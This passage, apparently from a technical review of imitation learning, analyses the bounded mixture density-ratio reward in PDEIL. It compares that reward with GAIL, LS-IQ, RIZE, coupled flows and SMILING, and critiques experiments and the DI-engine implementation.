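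When I₂ is infinite, as it is for the learner half as wide as the expert, the bounds use a lower moment I_k, the average of ω^k for some k between 1 and 2. The bias is then at most λ^(k−1) I_k, and the variance is at most I_k/(nλ^(2−k)), which does fall as λ rises. For the narrow learner, I_k is finite when k is below 4/3. At k = 1.2 and λ = 0.5, the bounds are 1.2 for the bias and 2.4/n for the variance, while the average weight actually has a bias of 0.16 and a variance of 0.05/n. The bounds therefore show that both quantities are finite, but greatly overstate them.

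Dividing by the mixture gives considerable protection against extreme errors. With plain weights, the error exceeded with probability δ can grow in proportion to 1/√δ. With a well-chosen λ and a finite I₂, it grows only in proportion to √log(1/δ). For δ = 0.001, these factors are 32 and 2.6. Metelli, Russo and Restelli later show in *Minimax off-policy evaluation and learning with subgaussian and differentiable importance weighting* that, given enough samples and sufficiently different distributions, no estimator can improve on the mixture's worst-case rate by more than a constant factor.

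These guarantees assume the plain weights are known exactly, which is realistic when both policies are available as computer programs. Liu and colleagues have to estimate their densities, so the theorems account for how much the weight varies from state to state but not for errors in the estimates.

### What justifies α = 0.5?

Liu and colleagues say only that α = 0.5 is "intuitively" a reasonable balance between bias and variance, but it often isn't for estimating the plain ratio. In the example with a million recorded states, the plain estimate is typically wrong by about 10 and the relative ratio by 98. Approximating the plain ratio there would require a far smaller α.

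Metelli and colleagues' theory makes the same point. Their recommended value is

λ = √(2 log(1/δ)/(3 I₂ n))

which shrinks as the number of samples grows, because more data reduce the variance but leave the bias unchanged. In one of their experiments I₂ is about 28. At 95% confidence, the formula gives λ = 0.085 for 10 samples and 0.0085 for 1,000.

Heavier mixing nevertheless gives lower error in that experiment. With 500 samples, the average error is 6.73 with plain weights, 2.72 at λ = 0.1, 2.47 at λ = 0.2 and 2.18 at λ = 0.5. But the experiment is a weak test of bias because the quantity being averaged is 100 cos(2πy), a rapidly oscillating function whose mean is almost exactly zero under both distributions. Even ignoring the weights would introduce almost no bias, so a large λ adds little here.

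The best theoretical argument for equal shares comes from importance sampling with several candidate distributions. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (He and Owen, 2014) builds on a guarantee that Owen and Zhou published in 2000. If a share α_j of n samples comes from each distribution j, and the known densities are used to subtract some of the noise, the variance is no worse than it would be with only the nα_j samples from the best distribution. With two distributions and equal shares, the variance is at most twice what it would be if every sample came from the better one. With shares of 90% and 10%, it could be 10 times as high if the better distribution received the smaller share. Equal shares therefore minimise the worst case for someone who doesn't know which distribution is better.

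This supports α = 0.5 only by analogy. The guarantee requires samples from the mixture and the additional noise reduction, and Liu and colleagues use neither. It also applies to the variance of one average, whereas a reward has to guide a policy. He and Owen prefer to optimise the shares when data are available, with a small minimum for each. With two distributions, a minimum share of 10% raises the variance by only about a tenth.

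Symmetry is another possible argument for α = 0.5. At that value, a state that the learner visits a tenth as often as the expert has a weight of 1.82, and one that it visits ten times as often has a weight of 0.18, so both weights are 0.82 away from 1. These distances are equal only at α = 0.5, but it isn't obvious that an imitation learner should treat the two kinds of error equally.

The experiments of Yamada and colleagues give some practical support for a middle value of α. In one set, they tested whether two samples came from the same distribution, using ten datasets where the distributions differed. On average, the test missed the difference 46% of the time at α = 0, 42% at α = 0.5 and 52% at α = 0.95. At α = 0.95, the relative ratio is so flat that it is hard to distinguish from a constant. The advantage of 0.5 over 0 is small and inconsistent, since each had the lowest miss rate on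 four datasets.

They also trained classifiers to recognise a new user's activity from the motion sensor in a portable music player, using labelled data from other users. They weighted the other users' data to resemble the new user's, using either the plain ratio or the relative ratio at 0.5, and compared both with no weighting. For distinguishing walking from cycling, accuracy was 85.4% with the plain ratio, 89.2% with the relative ratio and 88.0% without weights. The relative ratio also had the highest average accuracy on the other two tasks, but by smaller margins over the next best method.

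In their outlier-detection experiments, however, the best α depended on the number of dimensions. They measured how reliably the estimated ratio ranked normal samples above outliers, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On artificial data with one dimension, the score was 0.933 at α = 0 and 0.896 at α = 0.95. With ten dimensions, α = 0.95 did better, scoring 0.859 compared with 0.842 at α = 0. On newsgroup posts described by 100 numbers, the score for one topic was 0.67 at both α = 0 and α = 0.5, but 0.82 at α = 0.95. Ratios are harder to estimate in high dimensions, so a smoother target helps more there.

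This suggests a smaller α when the learner has many samples and few dimensions, and a larger one when it has few samples and many dimensions. It would be better to choose α from the data, as Metelli and colleagues do with λ. They can do this because the quantity they want to estimate doesn't depend on λ. The corrected reward has no fixed target, because some of its departure from the plain ratio is useful. Minimising only the variance of w_α would always give α = 1, where the weight is constant. Choosing α well therefore seems to require training policies with several values of α and comparing how closely they imitate the expert.

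## Does the corrected reward work in experiments?

Liu and colleagues used their method, Probability Density Estimation based Imitation Learning (PDEIL), to train policies with five values of α on two small simulated tasks. PDEIL follows the watching, trying and learning stages described earlier, but its trying stage updates the corrected reward instead of the plain one.

Both tasks come from Gym, a widely used collection of test environments, and Liu and colleagues hid the true rewards during training.

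| | CartPole | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Balance a pole on a moving cart | Swing a pole up and hold it there |
| State | Four numbers | Three numbers |
| Action | Push left or right | A torque from −2 to 2 |
| True reward per step | 1 | Between about −16 and 0 |
| Episode length | Until the pole falls, at most 500 steps | Always 200 steps |
| Model of the expert's actions | Support vector machine | Gaussian over states and actions |
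| Reinforcement learning algorithm | PPO | SAC |
| Learning steps per round | 10 | 5,000 |

A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes with as wide a margin as possible. The state densities are single Gaussians in both tasks. Training lasts 100 rounds of 1,000 practice steps each, equal in total to 200 full-length episodes of CartPole or 500 of Pendulum.

Density estimation is unusually easy in CartPole. A Gaussian over the four variables that describe its state has 14 parameters, and one full-length demonstration provides 500 states to fit them. A Gaussian over the simulated Humanoid's 376 variables would have 71,252 parameters.

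The model of the expert's actions is less suitable for Pendulum because it predicts the torque as a linear function of the state. The motor is too weak to lift the pole directly, so an expert first pushes in the direction the pole is moving to build up speed, then pushes against the motion near the top to stop it. A linear function has only one coefficient for velocity, so it cannot represent both behaviors.

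### Comparison with cloning and GAIL

Liu and colleagues report that PDEIL with α = 0.5 learned policies reasonably close to the expert's on both tasks. They also trained PDEIL, behavioural cloning and generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) on one, two or five expert episodes. GAIL rewards the learner for behaviour that a classifier mislabels as the expert's. They conclude that PDEIL needs less practice and less computation than existing methods.

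It is fairly easy to need less practice than GAIL. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) report that GAIL can need up to 25 million steps of practice on simulated robots. Their method reduced the practice needed by a factor of ten on average, mainly by reusing old experience. Liu and colleagues do not compare PDEIL with this method.

Behavioural cloning may be the harder baseline to beat. Kostrikov and colleagues note that it is competitive with GAIL when the demonstrations are complete. One complete CartPole episode contains up to 500 examples of a choice between two actions, which should be enough to train a reasonable classifier.

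### CartPole pays for staying alive

The corrected reward is never negative, so a learner can increase its total reward by making the episode last longer. Kostrikov and colleagues describe this bias in GAIL. GAIL's usual reward is −log(1 − D), where D is the classifier's estimated probability that the behaviour is the expert's. This reward is always positive, and the learner gets none after the episode ends.

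One example of the problem is a task with a start, a middle and a goal. The expert goes from the start to the middle and then to the goal, which ends the episode. A learner could go back from the middle to the start and collect the reward for the first move again. With a discount factor of 0.99, this detour increases the learner's total discounted reward unless the reward for the first move is less than about 2% of the reward for reaching the goal. When the classifier is optimal for a learner that makes one detour, the reward for the first move is 63% of the reward for reaching the goal, so the detour is favored.

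The corrected reward still favors a learner that never finishes. If the learner moves back and forth forever between the start and the middle, it divides its time between them exactly as the expert does, so the state weight is 1 in both places for every α. Each expert action earns 1 and going back earns 0. The expert's total discounted reward is 1.99, while the learner's is about 50. Refreshing the reward does not help, because the two state densities remain identical.

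This is consistent with the proof that the expert is the best policy, because the proof also counts the discounted time after an episode ends. If we treat the finished episode as a state where the expert stays forever, the expert spends 98% of its discounted time there. At the expert's own densities, it then earns 1 per step forever, for a discounted total of 100, and going back and forth is no longer worthwhile.

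Kostrikov and colleagues make a similar correction to GAIL. They add a number to the state, 0 until the episode ends and 1 afterward, and let the classifier learn a reward for the finished state. They tested this on simulated tasks where a robot arm had to reach a block or push it next to another one. GAIL's usual reward failed completely without the correction, even with 600 human demonstrations, but with the correction the arm quickly learned to imitate the demonstrators.

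PDEIL has no such correction. Adding a finished state would also require a better density model, because a single Gaussian cannot represent both ordinary states and a separate cluster of finished ones.

On CartPole, however, the bias helps the learner. The true reward is 1 for every step the pole stays up, so any constant positive reward would teach the same task without demonstrations. The corrected reward varies but still strongly favours survival. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, a learner that keeps the pole up for 500 steps at an average reward of 0.5 gets a discounted total of 49.7. One that drops the pole after 20 steps gets only 36.4, even with the maximum reward of 2 at every step.

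Kostrikov and colleagues tested how well a learner performs when it is rewarded only for surviving. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they used an untrained classifier that output 0.5 for every input, so the reward was constant and contained no information about the expert. The learner still scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score and more than behavioural cloning achieved.

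The documentation for the imitation library warns against variable-length episodes for this reason and uses CartPole as an example. PDEIL's success on CartPole is therefore weak evidence that its density estimates are useful. The estimates could even be somewhat harmful. When the pole is almost upright, the expert may push either way, so the support vector machine probably gives each action a probability near 0.5. When the pole leans, the right action is clearer and earns more reward. A learner might therefore earn slightly more by letting the pole lean, as long as it doesn't fall.

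### What went wrong at α = 0?

Pendulum is a better test because every episode has the same length. Liu and colleagues trained learners with α set to 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 on both tasks. They discuss only the poor result for α = 0 on Pendulum, which they attribute to misleading rewards.

The difference in widths described earlier makes this plausible. On CartPole, an expert keeps the pole and cart near the centre, while a beginner lets the pole tip and the cart drift. The beginner's density is probably wider than the expert's in most directions, so the ratio should stay moderate. On Pendulum, a beginner mostly swings around the bottom, while the expert passes through it quickly and spends most of its time at the top.

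The reward should be high at the top, but its dependence on velocity could still mislead the learner. Suppose the expert's angular velocity has a standard deviation of 2, because the demonstrations include fast swings, and the beginner's has a standard deviation of 1. If velocity is independent of the other state variables, then at any given angle the plain ratio is about 730,000 times higher at a velocity of 6 than at a standstill. The learner would have a strong incentive to spin through the top instead of stopping there. With α = 0.5, if the weight at the top is close to its maximum of 2 at a standstill, extra speed adds almost nothing.

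However, Liu and colleagues do not report which states had the highest rewards or whether the learner moved towards them. The plain reward could also fail because of its scale. SAC trains a neural network to predict future rewards, and a few enormous values can ruin its predictions even if the learner never seeks out the states that produce them. In that case, capping the plain reward might work as well as dividing by the mixture, but Liu and colleagues do not test this.

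Comparing Pendulum with CartPole does not isolate the cause either, because the two experiments also use different reinforcement learning algorithms, action models and numbers of learning steps between refreshes.

When α = 1, the learner's density has no effect on the reward, so the trying stage only collects experience. If α = 1 works as well as α = 0.5 on a task, there is no evidence that estimating the learner's density helps on that task. Liu and colleagues plot this comparison but do not discuss it. They also do not say how many random seeds they used, meaning how many times they repeated each run with different random numbers. Kostrikov and colleagues used ten. Results in reinforcement learning often vary a lot between seeds, so a small difference between two values of α would mean little without knowing how many were used.

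### Does the learned reward resemble the true one?

Liu and colleagues also checked the corrected reward against the true reward on Pendulum. They give the correlation for four consecutive rounds as examples.

| Round | Correlation with the true reward | Approximate range of true rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.19 | −0.4 to 0 |
| 14 | 0.37 | −0.125 to 0 |
| 15 | 0.70 | −0.15 to 0 |
| 16 | 0.76 | −0.15 to 0 |

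They conclude that the corrected reward can guide the learner to a competent policy. The increase in correlation is large, from 0.19 (4% of the variance) to 0.76 (58%). But these results cover only four of the 100 rounds, and the correlation could have fallen again later.

The range of true rewards is a bigger limitation. Pendulum's true reward falls with the square of the pole's angle from upright, in radians, and with speed and torque. A reward of −0.4 means the pole is at most 36° from upright, and −0.15 means at most 22°. Swinging the pole up from the bottom would produce rewards below −9. The comparison therefore covers only states near the goal, not the rarely visited states where the plain ratio is supposed to fail.

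A high correlation doesn't necessarily mean that imitation succeeded, either. With exact densities and discrete actions, a learner that matched a deterministic expert would earn 1 at every step, and a constant reward can't correlate with anything. With Pendulum's continuous actions and a fitted Gaussian, the matched learner's reward would vary, but only because the expert's torque differs from the linear prediction. The correlation in round 16 must come from the remaining differences between the densities, errors in the fitted models, or both. Correlation with the true reward is therefore a poor measure of progress, though this doesn't make the corrected reward itself bad.

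### An open-source version

DI-engine, a general reinforcement learning library, implements PDEIL in *Source code for ding.reward_model.pdeil_irl_model*. Like Liu and colleagues, it uses single Gaussians for the densities, a support vector machine for discrete actions, and α = 0.5 by default. It estimates the Gaussians from the mean and covariance of the recorded states, without discounting later steps.

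DI-engine also has a safeguard against small denominators. It calculates rewards for a batch of states at a time and sets them all to zero if every denominator in the batch is below 10⁻⁴. A single larger denominator turns the safeguard off. For example, if one state has a denominator of 0.01 and another has a denominator of 10⁻¹², an expert state-action density of 10⁻⁶ in the second state still produces a reward of a million. The safeguard therefore offers little protection at α = 0. This problem cannot occur at α = 0.5 with discrete actions, because the mixture limits the reward.

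The threshold can also remove good rewards. A Gaussian with independent variables, each with a standard deviation of 1, has a peak density of 0.025 in four dimensions but only 0.00004 in 11, the size of Hopper's state. If the expert and learner both had this 11-dimensional density, every denominator would be below the threshold and every reward would be zero, even though the learner visited each state as often as the expert. Measuring the same states in different units could raise the densities above the threshold.

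For discrete actions, the code appears to contain a more serious bug. The support vector machine produces a table of action probabilities, with one row per state and one column per action. The code needs to pick the column for the action taken in each state, but it uses the action number to pick a row. On CartPole, action 0 therefore selects both probabilities for the first state in the batch, and action 1 selects both for the second. The result has the wrong shape to multiply by the state densities, so the calculation should fail on any batch of more than two states. Anyone repeating the CartPole experiment would have to fix this first.

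The continuous version also has numerical problems. It divides the expert's state-action density by the expert's state density to get the action density, then multiplies by the state density again. Far from the demonstrations, roughly 14 standard deviations from the mean, both densities round to zero, and dividing zero by zero gives an undefined reward. The code also stops with an error if a covariance matrix is singular, which would happen if the expert's torque were an exact linear function of the state, making the expert deterministic as Theorem 2 requires.

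DI-engine calculates rewards on a copy of the stored experience, so an old step can receive a new reward when the learner reuses it. This keeps rewards up to date, but it can also make the plain ratio misleading in another way. If the learner has stopped visiting a state, the newly fitted estimate of the learner's density there may be close to zero, which gives the old step a very large reward even if the learner isn't exploring.

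No one seems to have published an independent replication of either experiment. DI-engine (2024) lists 57 algorithms with links to documentation, code or runnable examples, including GAIL and several other imitation methods but not PDEIL. The density-based method in the imitation library rewards the expert's estimated log density without dividing by the learner's, so it is not a substitute. The closest independent evidence is Freund and colleagues' unsuccessful attempt to build a reward from two separately fitted flows, but they used the logarithm of the ratio and did not divide by a mixture.

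## How do other imitation methods keep the density ratio from misleading the learner?

Most imitation methods avoid fitting two separate density models. Adversarial methods instead derive the ratio from the output of a single classifier. That ratio can still be far too large or wrong, and it can be meaningless in states that appear in neither dataset. The methods differ in which of these problems they address.

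### A classifier's output is already a mixture ratio

GAIL trains a classifier D(s,a) to maximise the average of log D over the expert's data plus the average of log(1 − D) over the learner's. For one state-action pair, this sum is ρ_e log D + ρ_π log(1 − D), where both densities are those of the pair (s,a). Setting its derivative to zero gives ρ_e/D = ρ_π/(1 − D), so the ideal classifier is

D(s,a) = ρ_e(s,a) / [ρ_e(s,a) + ρ_π(s,a)]

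The ratio GAIL estimates is half the relative density ratio at α = 0.5, with state-action densities instead of state densities. GAIL was therefore estimating a bounded mixture ratio in 2016, five years before PDEIL.

In theory, 2D would be a better reward than PDEIL's. Its average over the learner's data is the sum of 2ρ_eρ_π/(ρ_e + ρ_π), the harmonic mean of the two densities, and reaches its maximum of 1 only if the densities are identical. This holds even if the expert varies its actions. At the pillar that the expert passes on the left 60% of the time, a learner that copies these proportions scores 1, and one that always goes left scores 0.75. Under PDEIL's reward they score 0.52 and 0.60, so the learner that always goes left is wrongly ranked higher. With continuous actions, 2D never exceeds 2, whereas PDEIL's reward could reach 80 in the earlier torque example.

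### The reward formula decides whether the bound survives

Adversarial methods usually transform the classifier's output D before using it as a reward, and many of these transformations remove the bound. In the rest of this section, t = D/(1 − D) is the ratio of the state-action densities. The table shows four possible rewards.

| t | log t | log(1 + t) | 2t/(1 + t) | (t − 1)/(t + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
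| 0.01 | −4.6 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.98 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 1.98 | 0.98 |
| 10¹⁰ | 23.0 | 23.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) gives GAIL's original reward as −log(1 − D). Since 1 − D = 1/(1 + t), this reward equals log(1 + t). It has no upper limit, but it grows so slowly that a ratio of 10 billion gives a reward of only 23. For the learner whose positions are half as spread out as the expert's, the log ratio is −0.7 at the centre and 23 at x = 4. The learner still has an incentive to move outwards, but a few lucky steps there would no longer outweigh all its other rewards.

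The reward log t is the classifier's logit, its output before conversion to a probability. *PDM* (2026), which describes a method for legged robots, also uses the logit as the reward and notes that this reward can fall sharply. If the classifier is 99.99% sure that a state came from the learner, the logit is −9.2, and it falls without limit as that certainty approaches 100%.

Some methods need the density ratio itself. *DexDICE* (2026), which learns from fixed datasets, trains a classifier and converts its output D to the ratio D/(1 − D). This removes the protection that the mixture provided. An output of 0.9999 gives a ratio of 9,999 and an output of 0.99999 gives 99,999, so a classifier error of 0.00009 can change the ratio tenfold.

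### Clipping and mixing

Clipping the ratio is a simpler way to limit it, and replaces t with min(t, M) for some maximum M. With M = 2, clipping has the same ceiling as mixing at α = 0.5, but it leaves every ratio below 2 unchanged. Mixing changes all of those ratios except 0 and 1, for example turning 1.5 into 1.2.

Clipping loses the order of the neglected states. Two rooms with ratios of 300 and 100 both get a reward of 2, while mixing gives them 1.993 and 1.980. Losing the order can help when the large ratios are mostly noise. For the narrow-Gaussian learner, the clipped reward is flat beyond x = 0.96, so it has no reason to go further out. The mixture reward keeps rising, though it is already 1.99 at x = 2.

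The two also differ in what they teach. If we clip PDEIL's state ratio and hold the expert's action probabilities aside, the learner's average reward becomes the sum of

ρ_π(s) min[ρ_e(s)/ρ_π(s), M] = min[ρ_e(s), Mρ_π(s)]

With M = 2, a learner gets full credit in any state it visits at least half as often as the expert does. The robot that occasionally gets stuck in the storeroom meets this condition in the other three rooms, so it still scores 0.990, the same as the robot that occasionally waits. Mixing lowers the stuck robot's score to 0.947. Clipping therefore limits the size of the reward, but the score still depends little on where the learner goes, as with the plain ratio.

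Neither the mixture nor clipping removes the incentive to overshoot while the reward is frozen. In the earlier two-state task, crossing to the neglected state was worth 196 with the mixture, and staying was worth 99.5. With the ratio clipped at 2, crossing was worth 198 and staying 99.

### Searching for a better curve

Chirra and colleagues let a computer search for the function that turns the ratio into a reward. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, combined and modified existing reward functions, written as short programs. The researchers trained a policy with each of 200 candidates on a simplified version of the game Space Invaders and kept those whose behaviour came closest to the expert's. The winner, which they call DAIL, can be written as

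r = [t/(1 + t)] × [t²/(1 + t²)]

The first factor is the classifier's output D, and the second is a steeper version of it. Both lie between 0 and 1. On the game used for the search, DAIL reduced the distance from the expert's behaviour by 20% and raised the score by 12.5% compared with GAIL.

Over 16 runs per task, it also clearly beat GAIL, FAIRL and the log-ratio reward on two other simplified Atari games. It had the best average on five simulated robots, although the log-ratio reward had a slightly higher median. FAIRL did poorly on both the games and the robots, which Chirra and colleagues attribute to its unbounded negative rewards. At t = 100, FAIRL's reward is −461, so it heavily penalizes the learner for going where it should go more often.

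Chirra and colleagues tested each of DAIL's two factors alone as a reward. DAIL's full reward did best, the steeper factor came second, and the plain classifier output, which equals half the mixture ratio, did worst.

Their explanation concerns low ratios, not high ones. During training, most of the estimated log ratios lay between −1 and 0, with a tail down to about −2 that they associate with nearly random behaviour. At a log ratio of −2, the mixture still gives 24% of the reward it gives when the densities match. GAIL gives 18%, the steeper factor 3.6% and DAIL 0.9%. Changing α would not lower the mixture's reward much, because the relative ratio is never below the density ratio t when t is less than 1. At a log ratio of −2, that keeps the reward at 13.5% or more of its value when the densities match.

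This is evidence that an upper bound alone does not make a reward good, but I don't think it shows that the mixture fails in general.

The comparison used only the game on which the search had selected DAIL, which favours DAIL. The estimated ratios also stayed moderate, so the experiment hardly tested the extreme values that the mixture was meant to control.

### Penalising large rewards

Another way to limit the reward is to penalise large values while learning it. IQ-Learn (2021) learns a Q-function, which estimates the total future reward after each action. The Q-function implies a reward, equal to the value of the current action minus the discounted value of the next state. In theory, IQ-Learn penalises the square of this reward on the expert's data. This proved unstable with continuous actions, so the published code penalises it on the learner's data too. In *LS-IQ*, Al-Hafez, Tateo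 and colleagues (2023) worked out the effect of this change.

The reward r should be high on expert data, low on learner data and small overall, so it maximises

E_{ρ_e}[r] − E_{ρ_π}[r] − c{αE_{ρ_e}[r²] + (1 − α)E_{ρ_π}[r²]}

where c sets the strength of the penalty. For one state-action pair, this is (ρ_e − ρ_π)r − c[αρ_e + (1 − α)ρ_π]r², and setting the derivative to zero gives

r = (ρ_e − ρ_π) / (2c[αρ_e + (1 − α)ρ_π])

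The mixture appears in the denominator because the penalty covers both datasets. At α = 0.5, the value used in all the LS-IQ experiments, the reward becomes

r = (1/c)(ρ_e − ρ_π)/(ρ_e + ρ_π)

This is the relative density ratio minus 1, divided by c, so it always lies between −1/c and 1/c.

The extreme values of α show why the penalty should cover both datasets. Penalising only the learner's data (α = 0) gives (t − 1)/(2c), which is the plain ratio shifted and scaled. Penalising only the expert's data (α = 1), as IQ-Learn does in theory, gives (1 − 1/t)/(2c), which has an upper limit but no lower one. At c = 0.5 and t = 0.0001, it is −9,999. IQ-Learn's theoretical penalty therefore produces enormous punishments where the expert has hardly been, which is the opposite of the misleading reward problem.

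Substituting the best reward at α = 0.5 back into the objective leaves

(1/2c) Σ (ρ_e − ρ_π)²/(ρ_e + ρ_π)

which the learner tries to minimise. Apart from the factor 1/c, this is the chi-square divergence between the expert's density and the equal mixture. It is zero when the densities match and 1/c when they do not overlap at all. It also equals 2PE_0.5/c, where PE_0.5 is the gap that Yamada and colleagues measure. The corrected reward in PDEIL penalises the same gap, but between state densities.

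Al-Hafez and colleagues also noticed that the penalty depends on the policy, because it includes the learner's data. The policy should therefore maximise r + c(1 − α)r² rather than r alone. With c = 1 and α = 0.5, this equals (w² − 1)/2, where w is the relative ratio. Apart from the constant, this is the state-action version of the real benefit of spending more time in a state, which PDEIL's frozen reward gets wrong. Al-Hafez and colleagues estimate the extra term with a second network, but including it had little effect in their experiments.

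### From a bounded reward to bounded values

LS-IQ learns its reward by regression, without calculating any densities. Completing the square in its objective shows that the reward has a target of 1/c on expert data and −1/c on learner data. If nine of every ten samples of a state-action pair come from the expert, the reward that minimizes the squared error is 0.9/c − 0.1/c = 0.8/c, the same value the formula above gives.

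These fixed targets also bound the Q-function. With c = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, rewards lie between −2 and 2, so total discounted future reward must lie between −200 and 200. A neural network can still produce values outside this range, so LS-IQ clips the values it uses as training targets.

In an ablation on the simulated Humanoid, the robot learned to walk when training used both clipping and a proper value for the state after an episode ends. The average value of falling over was then close to −200, as it should be. Without the correct final value, the average was only between −2 and −6, and some runs failed because the learner rated falling no worse than carrying on. When clipping was also removed, the Q-values exploded and the results varied widely between runs. The ideal reward was bounded in all three versions, so bounding the reward was not enough to make training stable.

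LS-IQ's most helpful and least justified change is to set the value of every expert state-action pair to its maximum, 200 in this example, instead of estimating it from the next state. This target is wrong once the learner matches the expert, because the ideal reward is then 0 everywhere, and so is the correct value. Al-Hafez and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed target introduces a bias and that they justify it only intuitively, but it improved performance significantly.

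In the main experiments, they compared LS-IQ with GAIL, IQ-Learn and two other methods on five simulated robots, using between 1 and 25 demonstrations and at least five runs per setting. LS-IQ matched or beat all of them. It did nearly as well without the expert's actions, which it inferred from consecutive states. They tuned c and the entropy bonus for each robot but mostly used published settings for the other methods, so part of the advantage may come from tuning. They also kept α at 0.5 throughout, so the experiments don't show whether that is a good choice.

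### Targets that move

Karimi and Ebadzadeh (2025), in *RIZE*, argue that fixed targets are too rigid because they treat every task alike. Their method sets separate targets for the expert's and the learner's data, λ_e and λ_π, and moves each towards the average reward on that data. It also learns the whole distribution of future reward instead of just the average.

They prove that the penalty alone pulls the reward to a weighted average of the two targets. This bounds the reward only if the targets themselves stay bounded. The full objective also pushes rewards up on expert data and down on learner data, so with exact densities the best reward is

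r = Dλ_e + (1 − D)λ_π + (2D − 1)/(2c)

If a classifier could separate the expert's data from the learner's perfectly, the reward on expert data would be λ_e + 1/(2c). The target would then rise to that value, which would raise the reward by another 1/(2c), and this would repeat without end. When the data overlap, the targets can settle, but the distance between them is (2A − 1)/[2c(1 − A)], where A is the average of D over the expert's data. At c = 0.5, this distance is 0.5 for A = 0.6 and 98 for A = 0.99. With moving targets, the reward therefore loses its guaranteed upper limit when the learner is most unlike the expert.

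RIZE's rewards stabilized on Half-Cheetah and Ant with ten demonstrations. RIZE was also the only method to reach the expert's level on Humanoid with three demonstrations, ahead of IQ-Learn, LS-IQ and SQIL, which uses fixed rewards of 1 and 0. However, the graph supporting this result shows only the best 25% of episode scores across five runs, so it is weak evidence of typical performance. LS-IQ did learn the Humanoid task in its own paper, but with different settings and a newer version of the simulator.

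On Ant, Karimi and Ebadzadeh also tried moving only one target and fixing the other at zero. Both versions got worse as training went on, and moving only the expert's target worked better than moving only the learner's. This suggests that the targets work best when both move, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from learning the distribution of future reward.

### Training two density models together

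Limiting the reward cannot help if the estimated ratio ranks states incorrectly. Freund and colleagues had this problem with their separately fitted flows, each of which had to estimate densities for data the other was fitted to.

They diagnosed the problem without running reinforcement learning. They trained a behavioural cloning policy, saved copies at different stages, and checked whether the learned reward was higher for the more skilled copies. With separate flows on Half-Cheetah, the reward did not rise with skill, so a learner would have had no reason to improve. This check can only rule out bad rewards, because many estimators passed it and then failed completely in reinforcement learning.

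Their solution, Coupled Flow Imitation Learning, trains both flows on one objective. It uses a formula for the Kullback–Leibler divergence due to Donsker and Varadhan:

KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ_e) = max_x {E_{ρ_π}[x] − log E_{ρ_e}[exp(x)]}

The best x is log(ρ_π/ρ_e) plus any constant. Freund and colleagues set x to the learner flow's log density minus the expert flow's, and use −x as the reward. Maximising the first term of the objective lowers the expert flow's density on learner data, and maximising the second lowers the learner flow's density on expert data. Each flow therefore trains on all the data whose density it must later estimate.

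They also squash x with 6 tanh(x/15), which keeps it between −6 and 6. The table shows scores averaged over five robots, with five runs each and one demonstration, on a scale where the expert scores 1. For versions they tested both with and without added noise, the table shows the better result.

| Reward model | Score |
|---|---|
| Coupled flows, squashed | 1.012 |
| Coupled flows, not squashed | −0.091 |
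| Ordinary network instead of two flows | 0.196 |
| Separate flows, squashed | 0.158 |
| Separate flows, not squashed | 0.090 |
| Expert's density alone | −0.001 |

Coupling and squashing both proved necessary. Coupling addresses error in estimating the density ratio, and squashing limits the ratio's size. An ordinary network trained with the same objective did poorly, which suggests that the structure of the flows also helps.

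These results are the best available evidence on whether a mixture denominator would rescue separately fitted densities. The mixture is itself a kind of squashing, because

2t/(1 + t) = 1 + tanh(½ log t)

The mixture and Freund and colleagues' function have the same shape when applied to the log ratio, but theirs is much wider. Starting from the point where the densities match, the mixture gets halfway to its ceiling at a ratio of 3, while their function gets halfway at about 3,800. Squashing the separate flows raised their score only from 0.090 to 0.158. A steeper curve might do somewhat better, but it would keep the same wrong ranking.

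For example, suppose the true ratio in a useless state is 0.01, but the expert's flow overestimates the density there by a factor of a million. The estimated ratio is then 10,000, and dividing by the mixture gives a reward of 2.0. In a useful state with a true ratio of 10, suppose the learner's flow overestimates the density by the same factor. The estimated ratio is then 0.00001, and the reward is almost 0. The mixture limits both rewards, but the learner still prefers the useless state.

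More recent methods also train on both expert and learner data. *Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (2025) argues that a density-like score learned only from expert data fails because the learner behaves badly for most of training, and the score was never trained on bad behaviour. Its method trains a network to give low values to expert data and high values to learner data. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) uses two networks to estimate density, one trained on expert data and the other on learner data. Both are trained to predict the outputs of the same fixed, random networks. Averaging over several of these random networks makes the reward steadier.

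### Comparing noise predictions instead of densities

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusing States and Matching Scores*, avoid both classifiers and density ratios. Their method, SMILING, borrows from diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise. It works as follows:

- It adds random noise of varying strength to the expert's states and trains a network to predict the noise.
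- It trains a second network in the same way on states from all the learner's previous policies.
- It rewards the learner for reaching states where the expert's network predicts the noise better than the learner's network does.

Predicting the noise is equivalent to estimating the score, the gradient of the log density. The noise spreads both distributions out, so they overlap more. In the earlier example, the expert's positions have a standard deviation of 1 and the learner's 0.5, and the plain density ratio at x = 4 is 13 billion. With almost no noise, the exact formula gives a reward of −6 at the centre and 234 at x = 4. With enough noise to raise the learner's standard deviation to 0.95, the rewards are −0.02 and 0.50.

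SMILING's reward is still unbounded and still draws this learner outwards, but it grows with the square of the distance rather than exponentially. In practice, Wu and colleagues also rescale each batch of rewards to a standard deviation of 0.1, which further limits any single value.

SMILING compares prediction errors because a more obvious method, estimating both scores and squaring the difference between them, can magnify estimation errors. Suppose the expert's score in some state is 100 and the learner's is 2, but the learner's is estimated as 2.1. The squared difference should be 98² = 9,604 but comes out as 97.9² = 9,584, an error of about 20. This error grows as the two scores get further apart. With SMILING's formula, the corresponding error is 0.1² = 0.01 regardless of the expert's score. This guarantee applies to the average over the learner's states, so the error in an individual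 state can still be larger.

In theory, the method also makes better use of demonstrations. When the total cost varies little between episodes for either the expert or the learner, the gap between them shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of recorded expert states, compared with the usual 1/√N for earlier methods with similarly general models. This result applies to a policy chosen at random from all those produced in training, not to the last one.

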